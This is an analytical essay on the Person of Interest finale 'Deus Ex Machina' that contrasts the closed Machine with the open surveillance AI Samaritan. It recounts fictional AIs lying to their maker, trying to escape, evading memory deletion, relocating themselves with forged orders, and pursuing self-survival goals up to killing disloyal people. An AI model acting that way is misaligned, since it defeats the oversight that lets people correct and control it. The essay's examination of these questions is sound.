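# "Deus Ex Machina" and the launch of Samaritan in Person of Interest

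## The series, the Machine and Samaritan before the finale

"Deus Ex Machina" is the third-season finale of *Person of Interest*, an American science fiction crime drama that Jonathan Nolan created for CBS. CBS broadcast the episode on May 13, 2014. In it, the private intelligence company Decima Technologies switches on Samaritan, an artificial intelligence that can watch the whole country, and the people who tried to prevent this go into hiding. The series ran for five seasons and 103 episodes, from September 2011 to June 2016.

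The Machine and Samaritan are both superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human across most kinds of thinking. The Machine is the first in the story and Samaritan is the second. Most of what is at stake in the finale comes from the differences between them.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government gives itself the right to read emails and monitor phone calls, but it has no way to sort what it collects. Harold Finch builds the Machine to do the sorting, and his partner Nathan Ingram sells it to the government for one dollar. The Machine takes in the government feeds (surveillance data such as camera pictures, calls and messages) and predicts planned violence. The government acts only on threats to national security, which it calls "relevant", through a secret programme code-named Northern Lights. Ordinary murders are classed as "irrelevant", and Finch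 sets out to stop those himself.

By the end of season 3 the main characters are these:

- Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer who lives under false names.
- John Reese, a former special forces soldier and CIA operative who does Finch's field work.
- Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin who killed "relevant" people without knowing that a machine had picked them out.
- Root, a hacker who reveres the Machine and has become its spokeswoman.
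- Lionel Fusco, a once corrupt New York detective whom Reese blackmailed into helping and who has since reformed.
- John Greer, a former British spy who runs Decima.
- Control, the official in charge of Northern Lights, who goes by her title.
- Ross Garrison, the US senator who oversees Northern Lights.

Peter Collier leads Vigilance, an armed anti-surveillance group that Greer secretly created. Nolan and his fellow producer Greg Plageman discussed Greer in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*. They conceived him as a composite of private data brokers, whose models included Google, Palantir and the traffic app Waze, and as a man who thinks the nation state is out of date.

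### How Finch limited the Machine

Finch had grounds for caution. Flashbacks in season 4 show him testing earlier versions of the Machine in late 2001. According to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, one version lied to him about who had added a line to its code, another tried to escape through Ingram's laptop, and another tried to kill him. The one he kept was the forty-third. (A viewer of the season 3 finale had not seen any of this yet.)

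A limit on what the Machine reveals shapes nearly every episode. For each crime it predicts, it gives only the Social Security number of someone involved, without the time, the place, or whether that person will be the victim or the killer. The novelist Peter Watts explains Finch's reasoning in the essay *Person of Interest* (2015). Finch thinks nobody can prevent terrorist attacks without watching everyone, but he trusts no one to do the watching, including himself. He therefore limited the Machine's output so that it could identify a danger without revealing private details that a corrupt official could use against innocent people.

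Finch also made the Machine a closed system. The government could only supply data and wait for numbers, and officials could not search its footage or ask it to find a particular person. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, Finch allowed no remote access because a hacker could use it to take control. Altering the Machine required physical access to its hardware, except that it could also respond to a cyberattack. Finch also encrypted the operating system and gave the government no plans or documentation. According to TV Tropes, a catalogue of storytelling devices, he did this to keep the state from adapting the technology to other purposes.

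Every midnight the Machine deleted its memories and rebuilt itself 1.618 seconds later from its core code and the relevant numbers. A season 5 flashback to 2006 shows how this began. The Machine asks Finch whether he has been drinking green tea and mentions that it is the twenty-fifth anniversary of his father's death. Finch decides that it should not behave like a person and writes code to erase it each night. It begs him not to run the code, but he does. Ingram thinks this is cruel. Finch answers that letting the Machine grow past its design is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford", though he regrets the act almost at once.

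The nightly deletion also erased the list of irrelevant numbers, so those people could not be saved. Ingram could not accept that and added a secret back door to the list in 2009. The following year a bomb killed him, and Finch discovered that the Machine had classed Ingram's case as irrelevant. Finch took over the back door. He has received the numbers through public payphones ever since, encoded as book titles and authors whose library classification numbers give the digits.

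It is less clear why Finch gave the Machine no voice. Root accuses him of creating a god and then enslaving it, without even a voice of its own. Watts points out that this is not quite right, because at the start of season 2 Reese asks a street camera for help and a nearby payphone rings, with a message spliced together from different speakers' voices. Finch probably had a mixture of the motives above. A machine that could converse could also reveal the details that a bare number leaves out, and it would seem more like the person he did not want it to become.

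Some of this had broken down by season 3. In late 2012 Decima planted a virus that eventually forced the Machine to crash and restart. Free of its old restraints on outside control, the Machine used forged orders to have itself moved from its government site to a place that even Finch did not know. It speaks to Root continuously, and in "Aletheia" it speaks through her to Control. TV Tropes' *Recap* of that episode opens with the line "I don't belong to anyone anymore." With Finch, though, the Machine mostly keeps to numbers. Nolan told Gizmodo that it can have a different relationship with each person, and that it respects the one Finch wanted.

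The state of its memory is less clear. Even before the crash, the Machine had got around the deletion by inventing a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, whose company's employees typed its encrypted memories back in. The Person of Interest Wiki leaves open how many of Finch's restrictions the virus removed, and the Machine is not clearly shown archiving its numbers until season 5, after Finch has rebuilt it. By the finale, then, the Machine is no longer silent and it is doubtful that it still forgets, but it still gives only numbers to nearly everyone except Root, and its design remains closed to them.

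### Samaritan and the open system

Samaritan enters the story in the December 2013 episode "Lethe". The Machine gives Finch the number of Arthur Claypool, an old friend from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who is dying of a brain tumour. Claypool turns out to have worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) on Samaritan, a rival to the Machine. It was meant to detect terrorists and suggest countermeasures, and Claypool was proudest that it understood what it was watching.

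According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, Claypool forced the program to delete pieces of its own code so that it had to evolve a repair when it restarted. On February 24, 2005, after 360,000 iterations, it managed this in ten hours. It ran for only thirty seconds because no chip of the time could run it at full power. Gizmodo compares this to the Machine's history, since both programs were repeatedly erased. However, Finch erased the Machine to stop it from growing, while Claypool used erasure to make Samaritan grow.

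The next day the government closed the project, citing civil liberties, but its real reason was that the Machine worked. Claypool adds that the NSA let PRISM, the real surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, continue as a smokescreen to draw public anger. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest: Lethe* (2013) is positive about the PRISM reference but calls Claypool "a middling source, at best".

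Claypool had kept two backup drives in a bank. In "Aletheia", the next episode, Vigilance attacks the bank while Control's men close in, and Finch and Claypool shut themselves in the vault. Finch reveals that he built the Machine and persuades his friend to smash the drives, but the ones they smash are copies, because the bank manager is an impostor who has already made the swap. She takes the real drives to Greer, who shoots her so that nobody else will know. Decima then steals six generators to power the system and, in "Root Path", gets a chip fast enough to run it. Nolan told Gizmodo that the idea of a second Machine came from the nuclear arms race, in which the Americans were never going to be the only ones with a bomb.

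Decima's AI, Samaritan, is an open system, meaning that its operators can question it, give it a target and see what it has gathered. Greer promotes this feature when he meets Senator Garrison. He complains that the Machine was compromised by its creator's ethics, whereas his own system "not only listens but obeys". Root and Finch's side sees the same feature as the danger. According to TV Tropes, they compare the Machine to a shield and Samaritan to a sword, with an interface that reads "Enter Target".

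| | The Machine | Samaritan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Harold Finch, with Nathan Ingram | Arthur Claypool; Decima later rebuilt it |
| Purpose | Predict terrorist attacks; through Ingram's back door, other killings too | Detect terrorists and suggest countermeasures; find anyone its operators name |
| Output | An identity number | A person's identity, location and profile, with a recommended action |
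| Access to data | Draws on the government feeds but keeps what it sees to itself | Needs the government feeds; operators can see what it gathers |
| Limits | Number only, closed, nightly deletion, no voice (some of these gone by season 3) | None of Finch's safeguards; held back only by missing hardware and feeds |

### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

By April 2014 Decima has the software and the chip for Samaritan, but it cannot monitor the country without the government feeds. Vigilance has just made those feeds easier to get by leaking documents about Northern Lights. In response, Garrison publicly denied everything and had Control shut the programme down, which left the government without a working system. The Machine now sends its relevant numbers to Root.

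In "Death Benefit", the Machine gives Finch the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman and known critic of government surveillance. The Person of Interest Wiki's scene-by-scene summary describes him as a representative from Illinois who chairs the House Rules Committee, which gives him great power over which bills move forward. The wiki's *Death Benefit* page instead puts him on the Senate Rules Committee, which cannot be right for a congressman. Finch and Reese assume that someone wants to kill him. Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to get close to him, sees Decima's men nearby, and drives off with him after a gunfight.

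They discover their mistake when they capture one of the Decima men and find orders on his phone to protect McCourt. Finch checks the congressman's shares and finds two weeks of suspiciously good trades. McCourt admits that Decima has been giving him inside tips, and that in return he will speed through the legislation it needs to get the feeds. Reese then realizes that Decima is protecting McCourt from the team itself, and concludes that the Machine sent them his number so that they would kill him.

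Finch concedes that this is possible, if one death would save vastly more lives, but he looks for another way. He threatens to report the share dealing, pleads with McCourt to drop the deal and offers him money. McCourt refuses because money is not his only motive. He distrusts the government, believes a private company will do the job better, and expects the public to be glad of the protection once the scandal has passed.

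The three then argue about it. Finch says he never meant people to die because of the Machine. Reese replies that people have been dying because of it for years, since the government used the relevant numbers to kill people. He adds that holding back can also do harm, as their friend Joss Carter, a police detective, is dead after an earlier act of restraint. Reese has the stronger case on the history. Shaw says that six months ago she would already have shot McCourt. She now prefers saving people, but they have only been able to do that by trusting the Machine, and she would trust it here as well. Finch refuses. He says that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist, and that if the Machine is asking for murder, "that's a place I can't go".

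Only Finch refuses outright to kill McCourt. The other two members of the team are ready to do it, and Reese draws his gun and walks into the study where McCourt is sitting. The story resumes with the police storming the house and finding McCourt on the couch, and Doux Reviews (2014) was unsure for a while whether Reese had killed him. But the team has spared McCourt, who is soon on the phone to Garrison, promising to get the bill through.

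The Person of Interest Wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The comparison leaves out the difficulty that Finch's team, unlike the person at the switch, can't see whom the killing would save. The team has only a nine-digit number, which Reese interprets as an order to kill. Finch designed the Machine to withhold its reasons so that nobody could abuse them, and it may now be telling him to have a man killed without explaining why.

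### The trial run in "Beta"

Greer has meanwhile offered Senator Garrison a test in which Greer would get the NSA's feeds for New York City for twenty-four hours in return for one terrorist. He promises no guns and no police, "just information". Garrison agrees after McCourt's call. Once the pictures start to arrive, Greer's first instruction is to find Harold Finch.

"Beta", broadcast two weeks later, covers the test. Samaritan is not yet running as a full AI and can only watch and follow. Four hours into the test, it has identified several dozen terrorists but has not found Finch. A technician suggests turning on its cognitive functions, but Greer answers that they do not have the hardware.

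Finch has disappeared, so Greer goes after Grace Hendricks, Finch's fiancée, who believes he died in 2010. The Machine sends out her number too, and Root steers Reese and Shaw through the city out of sight of the cameras. They reach Grace first and take her to Fusco's police station, but when they try to move her, Decima's men ram their car and abduct her. Reese, Shaw and Root escape to New Jersey, where Samaritan has no feeds. Finch then gives himself up in exchange for Grace. As the two pass each other on a bridge, Grace, who is blindfolded, stumbles. Finch steadies her, but she does not recognise him.

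Garrison sees a different test, in which Greer delivers a terrorist as promised and wins the senator's trust. The same day's surveillance also leads to a kidnapping that Garrison doesn't know about. An open system finds anyone its operators name, and Garrison has no way to check which names they have entered.

When the twenty-four hours are up, the feeds stop and Samaritan shuts down. Root has used the time to steal seven servers that Decima meant for Samaritan. Greer is holding Finch and sits down to talk with him.

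## How Samaritan is switched on

Greg Plageman and David Slack wrote "Deus Ex Machina", and Chris Fisher directed it. The story follows directly from "A House Divided", in which Greer talks with the captive Finch. Nolan told Roffman (2014), in *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem*, that the producers had discussed whether to bring Samaritan online in season 3 or at the end of season 4. As season 3 went on, they decided to "go for it".

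### Why the officials hesitate

After the trial run, Greer still needs permanent access to the government feeds, and some officials don't want to give it to him. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Garrison would rather buy Samaritan than hand over the state's data and then pay Decima for the results. Greer refuses to sell. He says Decima will run the system, pass on the critical information, and take the blame if there is a civil liberties scandal.

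Garrison takes this offer to a New York hotel, where he meets General Kyle Holcombe of the NSA, presidential adviser Manuel Rivera and Control. Control is appalled at first by the idea of helping Greer, but she knows that Vigilance is planning something big within twenty-four hours and argues that they need Samaritan to stop it. Rivera answers that the President won't risk another surveillance scandal, and agrees only to read her file on Vigilance.

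That night, Vigilance uses a computer worm to attack switches at the power company, blacking out New York. Collier's people shoot Holcombe and seize Control and Rivera. They then break into the building where Greer is holding Finch and take both men, along with Garrison, who is visiting. Collier did not expect to find Finch there.

The Machine has sent Reese five numbers that day, and the fifth is Greer's. Root correctly concludes that Vigilance is going after him, but Greer is also behind the whole attack.

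### A trial with one viewer

Collier puts his prisoners on trial in an old post office and demands to know who is responsible for Northern Lights. The court has a judge, a defence lawyer and a jury, but the judge belongs to Vigilance and the jurors serve at gunpoint. When Rivera disputes Collier's right to try him, Collier shoots him dead. Garrison claims to know nothing and then points to Control. She refuses to name the Machine's builder, and the jury finds her guilty. Collier is about to execute her when Finch calls out that he built the Machine.

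Finch offers to tell everything if Collier spares the others. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, Finch testifies that the Machine had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives by the time he handed it over.

Collier believes millions of people are hearing this, but Vigilance is transmitting the trial with satellite equipment from Rylatech, a company Decima has infiltrated. As TV Tropes' *Deus Ex Machina* explains, the video goes over a closed network to a Decima facility, and nearly all the viewers are bots. Greer later says that one person watched. There are hints of this earlier in the episode, when the Machine detects an anomaly in the transmission, the news covers only the blackout, and Fusco has no idea what broadcast Reese is talking about. The secret Finch thinks he has confessed to the whole world is therefore still safe.

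Meanwhile, Reese and Shaw cross the dark city with Hersh, Control's field agent and until now their enemy. Shaw realizes that Root is going after Samaritan alone and leaves to help her, on a bicycle that Hersh steals at gunpoint. Fusco arrives in an armoured police Hummer with Bear, the team's dog. Reese and Hersh then put on hockey masks to pass as members of Vigilance and trick a real member into telling them where the court is.

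Decima's gunmen arrive first, storming the courtroom just as Collier is about to have the prisoners shot, and they kill most of his people. Finch has been urging Collier to keep their bargain, and Collier seems to hesitate, but the attack comes before he decides.

### How Greer made the government ask

Greer takes Finch and the wounded Collier to a nearby roof and tells them that he created Vigilance. The Machine had prevented attacks so well that the state saw no need for a second system, and it closed Samaritan in 2005. Greer says that "gods are not easily born" and that he "needed a devil" to bring his into being, so he created an enemy that would frighten officials into asking for a second system.

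He started with Peter Brandt, who had good reason to hate surveillance. In 2010 the FBI arrested Peter's brother Jesse on a national security warrant because photographs showed him meeting a man whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group. Jesse was in fact the man's sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous. He killed himself in jail. Peter then got an anonymous text message asking whether he wanted to know what had really happened.

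Soon afterwards Peter Brandt found himself in a storage container, in front of a computer. Greer messaged him there without revealing his identity, described an insurgency called Vigilance, and offered him a part in it under the name Peter Collier. Greer sent more messages, and in 2012 he pressed Collier to do more than attack street cameras. By 2013 Collier was ready to execute a member whom he had exposed as an undercover FBI agent.

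Vigilance then helped Decima in two ways. Its leak led to the shutdown of Northern Lights, and the blackout and kidnappings made the group look like the threat Control had warned about. Decima still needed an attack that nobody could ignore. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014) quotes Greer calling this a "fresh atrocity", meant to remind people how bad things can be.

According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Nolan came up with the idea of making Vigilance a Decima plot. The writers left some clues. TV Tropes points out that Greer brought a large security detail to New York, that it was absent when Vigilance captured him, and that he smirks through the trial. Showbuzz Daily's *THE SKED Season Finale Review* (2014) found it suspicious that Vigilance recruited by computer and kept its leadership secret. The reviewer at Doux Reviews checked three earlier episodes and found only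 one clue, Greer's remark to Finch that he too had felt "the power of creation".

In the courthouse basement, Hersh finds Vigilance's technicians dead and a huge bomb wired to explode when the power comes back on. Reese tells him to get out, but Hersh stays. He has been fighting off gunmen and takes three bullets, and he is still trying to cut the right wire when Greer restores the power. Greer, Finch and Collier watch the building explode from the roof. Doux Reviews puts the number of innocent people killed in the dozens. Vigilance gets the blame because it chose the building and filled it with hostages.

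Greer no longer needs Collier, and his lieutenant Jeremy Lambert shoots Collier while Finch protests. Lambert then aims at Finch, but Reese arrives and spoils the shot, and Greer escapes.

Garrison now promises Greer the feeds. Rivera, who had refused on the President's behalf, is dead. io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* has Garrison and Control agree within minutes of their rescue, before the roof scene, but TVLine and the scene-by-scene summary in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* rewatch thread put Garrison's approval after the explosion. The later timing fits the scheme better. The rescue might have been enough to persuade Garrison, who was already half convinced, but the explosion gave him a justification to offer everyone else.

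### What Root and Shaw do at the server site

During the trial, Root arrives at a Decima facility in New Jersey, posing as a delivery driver. She is carrying the seven servers she stole during Samaritan's trial run. Three hackers the team knows from earlier cases have since prepared them: Daniel Casey, Jason Greenfield and a man known as Daizo. Root sent the hackers away before going in because the Machine had calculated that all four would die if they went together, but that she might survive alone.

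Shaw catches up with Root there. They overpower some guards, take their uniforms and cut the identity chips out of their arms to open the server room. Shaw wants to blow up the room, but Root explains that this would do no good because there are thousands like it around the world. They install the seven servers among Decima's own.

The episode encourages viewers to think this is sabotage. Root explains only at the end, in a voice-over, that she and the Machine "couldn't save the world" and had settled for protecting seven people who might be able to take it back. The servers give Samaritan a blind spot because each one "hard-codes it to ignore" a new identity. It is unclear from Root's wording whether there is one server for each person. The seven people are Root, Reese, Finch, Shaw and the three hackers.

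Cameras can still see the seven despite the servers. As io9 describes it, Samaritan believes that they are the people in their new papers and ignores them as long as they live accordingly. Finch can walk past a camera, but he has to live under his new identity. Dropping out of sight wouldn't work, because a person who goes off the grid becomes more noticeable to something like Samaritan. Plageman gave Roffman the real example of Osama bin Laden's compound, which attracted attention partly because no telephone or internet signals came from it. Root makes the same point when she says that "the only way to disappear is to appear".

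Fusco gets no new identity and apparently doesn't need one, because he isn't on Samaritan's list of targets. TV Tropes suggests that Samaritan either doesn't know about his link to the team or sees him as no threat because he has never heard of the Machine.

Root tells the others that they lost their last chance to stop Samaritan when they spared McCourt. "This was never about winning," she says. She had gone into the facility to prepare for defeat.

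### The launch

Decima's new headquarters are hidden inside a psychiatric institute in New York. When the feeds arrive, Samaritan starts up with its full cognitive abilities, and the screen shows the city from its point of view. It sorts people by whether they are "deviant". According to io9, it flags behaviour the Machine would ignore, such as watching pornography, downloading pirated films or making statements against the government. The episode doesn't establish why, but io9's reviewer doubts that Claypool would have designed it this way and guesses that Samaritan built its moral code from what the government and Decima fed it.

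An on-screen counter adds up the deviants, and TV Tropes puts the total at over 20 million Americans. Viewers in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread noticed a second, slower counter for people to be eliminated, so most of the deviants are under suspicion but not marked for death, at least for now. Members of Vigilance are among the first to die. Decima's men and the New York police hunt them with Samaritan's help, and Lambert kills one target inside a police precinct.

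Reese is treating Finch's wound at the team's base, an abandoned library, when Root calls and tells them to take an envelope with their new identities, destroy everything else and leave. Finch destroys his computers. He and Reese walk out moments before a police SWAT team breaks in and scatters photographs of people from past cases, including Carter, across the floor.

Root's voice-over continues as the four go their separate ways, Finch with the dog. As Control receives Hersh's autopsy report, Root says that people who might have been able to help are going to die. She also has a message from the Machine for Finch, who once told Reese that nobody can close Pandora's box after opening it. The Machine wants to remind him that in the myth, hope is left in the box.

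In the last scene, Greer wishes Samaritan good morning. It asks for his commands, but he replies that it is "quite the other way around" and asks, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" The screen reads "Calculating response", and the season ends.

Garrison doesn't know that he agreed to this. Greer had promised him an obedient system that Decima would control, but admitted to Finch in "A House Divided" that he had no intention of controlling Samaritan. The A.V. Club's *Person of Interest* review described this exchange as possibly the most unsettling thing in the episode, because Greer has killed countless people without wanting the power for himself.

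The title is a pun on "deus ex machina" ("god from the machine"), a device from Greek tragedy in which someone or something unexpected appears and resolves a hopeless situation. Here a god does come out of a machine, but its arrival makes the heroes' situation hopeless. The sudden rescue in the courtroom looks more like the traditional device until Greer turns out to have planned it. If Root had shut Samaritan down with a few servers, that would have been a real deus ex machina, and Doux Reviews said it would have "felt like cheating". Her servers do save seven people, but the story had shown her stealing the servers two episodes earlier, and the seven have to give up their old lives.

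## Who should decide what a superintelligence values

When Greer asks Samaritan for its commands, he lets the AI decide for itself what it wants. Nobody else in the finale would agree to that. Collier, Control, Finch and Root each have a different answer to who should decide, and all of them have reasons that are hard to dismiss.

### Collier and Control at the trial

Collier thinks that nobody should have the power to watch everyone, and that the public should judge the people who took it. His brother Jesse's case is a good argument for this. The photographs of Jesse were real, but the government drew the wrong conclusion from them. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the prosecutor told Collier that surveillance doesn't lie. Collier learned the innocent explanation only after the funeral, when the man in the photographs came to offer condolences. Collier took this explanation to a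 new prosecutor, who replied that innocent people don't kill themselves. Because the case was secret, the people who could have corrected the mistake never got the chance.

At the trial, Collier asks Finch whether he "gave one thought about people's rights" while building a weapon of mass surveillance. Finch had thought about those rights a great deal, but hardly anyone else had a say in what he decided.

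io9 points out that Collier's lawless trial repeats the injustice he condemns, and Doux Reviews was annoyed by his "smug assertions" of fairness. But these are objections to Collier more than to his view, since a proper court could ask the same questions. The faked broadcast is a bigger problem for his view, because the public can only judge what it sees, and Greer controlled what it saw.

Control believes the people responsible for national security may use this power. She tells the court that she was inside the Pentagon when Flight 77 hit it on September 11, 2001, and carried out the wounded. She has spent every day since killing the people responsible and anyone who wants to do it again. She thinks tapping some phone calls and reading some emails is a small matter by comparison. She also says that Collier has broken just as many laws as she has, and that she at least never "wrapped [herself]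 up in the American flag" to look like a hero.

Control defends Northern Lights more quietly to Rivera in "A House Divided". She describes his children's school and tells him that the program stopped a terrorist attack near it a year earlier. When Rivera says he would have heard about that, she answers that her people can't advertise what they do, and that others are free to object because her people protect them.

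This is persuasive about the benefits, but it also shows what is wrong with her position. Rivera advises the President, and even he didn't know. If he can't find out what Northern Lights has done, it is hard to see whom Control answers to. Garrison had just offered her an open system with "plausible deniability", which would let officials use Samaritan and deny knowing about it. She has also done more than read emails. According to MetaFilter's summary of "Aletheia", she tried to get access to the Machine by injecting Root with tranquillizers and amphetamines in turn, and then operated on Root's ear without anaesthetic. io9 calls Control a true believer who means it when she says she loves her country. That seems right, but nobody can check what she does, however sincere she is.

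### Finch and Greer in "A House Divided"

Greer calls Finch the father of artificial intelligence, and Finch replies that it was an unintended side effect. Greer accuses him of hobbling the Machine. Finch explains that it was developing unanticipated abilities at an exponential rate. He couldn't tell what it would become, and he feared that by the time he found out, it would be too late to stop it. He thought it might even decide that humanity was irrelevant.

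This goes further than Finch's worry about corrupt officials, because it would apply even if every official were honest. If the maker of an AI can't predict what it will value later, the safest course is to limit what it can do, whatever its values turn out to be. Finch still holds this view two seasons later. In the season 5 episode ".exe", according to TVmaze's *exe Recap*, he tells Greer that he will never cede control to Samaritan because nobody will ever know whether it has any concern for human lives.

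The weakness in Finch's position is that he chose the limits himself, in secret. He isn't fully comfortable with this, and Plageman told Roffman that Finch had "expressed his ambivalence on the stand" about his creation. His limits also didn't restrain anyone else. Greer wanted an AI without them, so he obtained Claypool's.

Greer believes that humans rule badly and that an AI should rule instead. As he looks out over the blacked-out city, he remembers being a child in the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. He tells Finch that the age of the nation state is over and that alliances are an illusion. He wants to live under a more just rule, which he expects Samaritan to provide by making decisions based on pure logic.

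In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, published after the finale, Nolan objected to calling Greer a fascist, since Greer's worldview comes from a lifelong campaign against fascism. Greer joined MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, took part in the Cold War between huge regimes, and concluded that "humans make terrible rulers". His years as a spy also taught him that political lines are meaningless and loyalty is for sale, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, so he might well prefer a ruler that nobody can bribe.

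Logic can help Samaritan reach a goal, but it can't determine which goal Samaritan should have. Greer never explains what Samaritan will aim at, and he can't promise anything because he doesn't intend to control it. When Finch warns him that he is overestimating AI, Greer replies that this is impossible but gives no argument. He has also just arranged a bombing to bring about the rule he claims will be more just.

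Greer probably believes in his ideals. In ".exe", Samaritan seals him in a room with Finch and turns on the fire suppression system to suffocate them both. Greer considers the sacrifice worth it and tells Finch that history will revere them. The reviewer Mark, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S04E10*, thinks Greer has no interest in a more peaceful world and simply wants control, but that is hard to reconcile with how he dies. If he is sincere, he is more dangerous, because nothing Samaritan does could change his mind.

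### Root and the case for trusting the Machine

Root sees the Machine as superior to humans and thinks they should free it, trust it and stop deciding for it. She has some evidence that it cares about people. While Control was torturing her, the Machine sent her Morse code through a phone, at a pitch Control was too old to hear. The message began with "sorry". At the end of the same episode, the Machine played the dying Claypool footage of his wife and of his student days with Finch. Neither the apology nor the footage prevented any attack, so they are hard to explain as part of the Machine's job.

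Reese draws the opposite lesson from the same period: he tells Finch that blindly trusting the Machine got Carter killed, and wonders whether it still cares who matters and who doesn't. To trust the Machine, Root also has to act without knowing its reasons, as Finch's team would have had to do with McCourt.

The Machine may deserve Root's trust, but her devotion isn't good evidence that it does. In ".exe", the Machine shows Finch simulations of a world in which he never built it. In the last one, Root works for Samaritan. She agrees with Greer that Senator Garrison will never appreciate what Samaritan has done, calls people like him "bad code", and offers to take care of him. It is only a simulation, but it suggests that Root would have revered whichever superintelligence she found first.

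### Where Samaritan's values come from

These disagreements depend on whether an AI gets its values from its maker. If it does, Control's position looks reasonable, because responsible people could build a responsible system. If an AI can end up with values its maker never chose, Finch has a reason to limit it and Collier has a reason to forbid it.

The series doesn't explicitly explain why Samaritan behaves as it does. The cause may be Claypool's original code. In ".exe", Finch says that Claypool was a good man and that Greer must have corrupted his work. Greer denies this and says he can't control Samaritan. The Person of Interest Wiki concludes that, if he is telling the truth, Samaritan was evil from the start. That doesn't follow, because Samaritan had been running for a year and a half by then and could have changed. Greer was also trying to persuade Finch to join forces with Samaritan,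 so his account may not be reliable.

Claypool didn't intend this. He agreed to destroy Samaritan once Finch told him that their enemies would use it to enslave people. But his good intentions prove little about his code, because he had made the program evolve its own repairs. Finch had good intentions too, and according to the Person of Interest Wiki, only one of his 43 versions of the Machine learned to care. The wiki also says that Finch used Claypool's ideas on artificial intelligence to build the Machine. If those ideas were enough to make an AI cruel, the surviving version should have been cruel too.

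Nolan pointed to Greer instead. He told Gizmodo in May 2014 that one big question for season 4 was what "precepts and ideas" Greer had added to Samaritan's original coding. That is only a hint, but "Beta" gives it some support. The A.V. Club describes the episode opening with Samaritan's two mandates on screen. The dominant one is to eliminate threats to national security, and the auxiliary one is to eliminate threats to the system's own survival. Samaritan's cognitive functions were still switched off during the trial run, so somebody must have given it these goals, and Decima had just rebuilt it.

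io9's guess, that the values came from the data Samaritan was fed, would explain why it flags people for things like pirated films, which neither Claypool nor Greer seems likely to care about. But the Machine watches the same country through the same kinds of feeds and ignores all of that. The data can't be the whole explanation, although it may have given Samaritan its idea of what is normal.

### The chess lesson

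The season 4 episode "If-Then-Else" shows how the Machine got some of its values. In a flashback, Finch sits alone at a chessboard in a New York park while the Machine texts him its moves. A fan transcript, *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy*, has the whole conversation. Finch says there are 72,084 possible games by the second move and 9 million by the third, and before he can finish, the Machine texts him the next figure, 318 billion. He tells it that the first move can be terrifying, but that there are nearly endless ways to fix a mistake, so it should relax and play. The Machine opens with f3, one of the worst first moves in chess, but is a grandmaster by the end of the afternoon.

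The Machine asks to play chess again, but Finch says he doesn't enjoy the game. It comes from a brutal age, he says, when people believed that kings were worth more than pawns. He doesn't think anyone is worth more than anyone else. He tells the Machine that people are "not a thing that you can sacrifice", and that anyone who looks at the world as a chess game deserves to lose.

This supports the idea that values come from the maker, through teaching as much as through code. The Machine had Finch to talk to while it was developing. Samaritan spent those years on backup drives, and when it came online with its full abilities, the first person it spoke to asked it for orders.

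The rebuilt Machine in season 5 shows how fragile such teaching can be. After Finch restores it, it relives everything it has ever seen as if it were happening today, including the 42 times Finch destroyed an earlier version. It classes the team as threats and sends an assassin to kill Reese. Finch corrects it by showing it pictures of the people it helped to save and telling it what the team did for them. Its behaviour changes because it understands its past differently, so io9's emphasis on data seems to fit this case better than it fit Samaritan.

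The McCourt case is stronger evidence against Finch's influence. The Machine had learned that people are not pieces to sacrifice, yet it still pointed the team towards killing a man. Finch's explanation was that one death might save vastly more lives, which is how a chess player justifies a sacrifice. The Machine may only have wanted the team to find McCourt and expected them to stop him some other way, but Root's later verdict on sparing him suggests that Reese interpreted the number correctly. The writers made the McCourt episode before the chess lesson, so they may not have planned the contradiction. Finch's lesson evidently wasn't an absolute rule for the Machine, and at most it made killing a last resort.

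The Machine's restraint may also depend on what Finch wants from it at the time. In season 5, after Samaritan's people kill Root, Finch asks the Machine whether it can get him out of jail. TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution* quotes its answer: "You created me; I can do anything you want me to." The Machine is willing to help Finch but also seems to judge him, since it has sent his number to his friends to warn them about what he might do.

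### The "correction"

Samaritan's conduct is clearest in "YHWH", the season 4 finale. Control learns that a "correction" is about to happen and thinks it is a bomb attack on the Supreme Court. When Garrison refuses to shut Samaritan down, she holds Greer at gunpoint. Greer tells her that there is no bomb and that the signs of an attack were a test of loyalty, which she failed by acting on them.

The real correction is a series of quiet killings and abductions. TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'* quotes Greer describing the targets as "disruptors, outliers" and the "disloyal". A Samaritan operative kills the gang leader Dominic and badly wounds his rival Elias. Others kill Control's agent Grice, and Greer's men take Control away. She had wanted officials to have this power, but her own office didn't protect her from it. Nolan told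 TVLine that the most frightening dystopia is one people can't see, in which something rearranges their lives and everything looks great.

Samaritan's choice of victims is evidence against io9's guess that its values came mainly from its data. It flagged millions of people as deviants when it was switched on, but it leaves those with pirated films alone and removes people who cause disorder or might turn against it. Claypool's goal of catching terrorists doesn't explain these choices either. Greer's views fit them better, because he had told Finch that the world needs structure and that Samaritan would provide it. The order to eliminate threats to its own survival explains why Samaritan removes disloyal officials.

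The same outlook appears in ".exe", where Greer shows Finch the good Samaritan has done, and a colleague says it has killed only a small minority of people. Greer believes that a "Great Filter", a barrier most civilizations don't survive, is coming and that Samaritan is building an ark. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) remarks that this treats the worthy part of humanity as the animals on board.

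So Nolan's suggestion fits best, although the series never shows Greer writing these values into the code. He may have influenced Samaritan mostly by what he left out, since he gave it power and a reason to survive but never taught it that people matter. A simpler reason for the contrast between the two AIs is that the story needed it. In Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, Plageman said that nobody knows whether an AI would have a sense of morality, so the writers made one that does and one that may not. We therefore can't settle from their histories where a real AI's values would come from.

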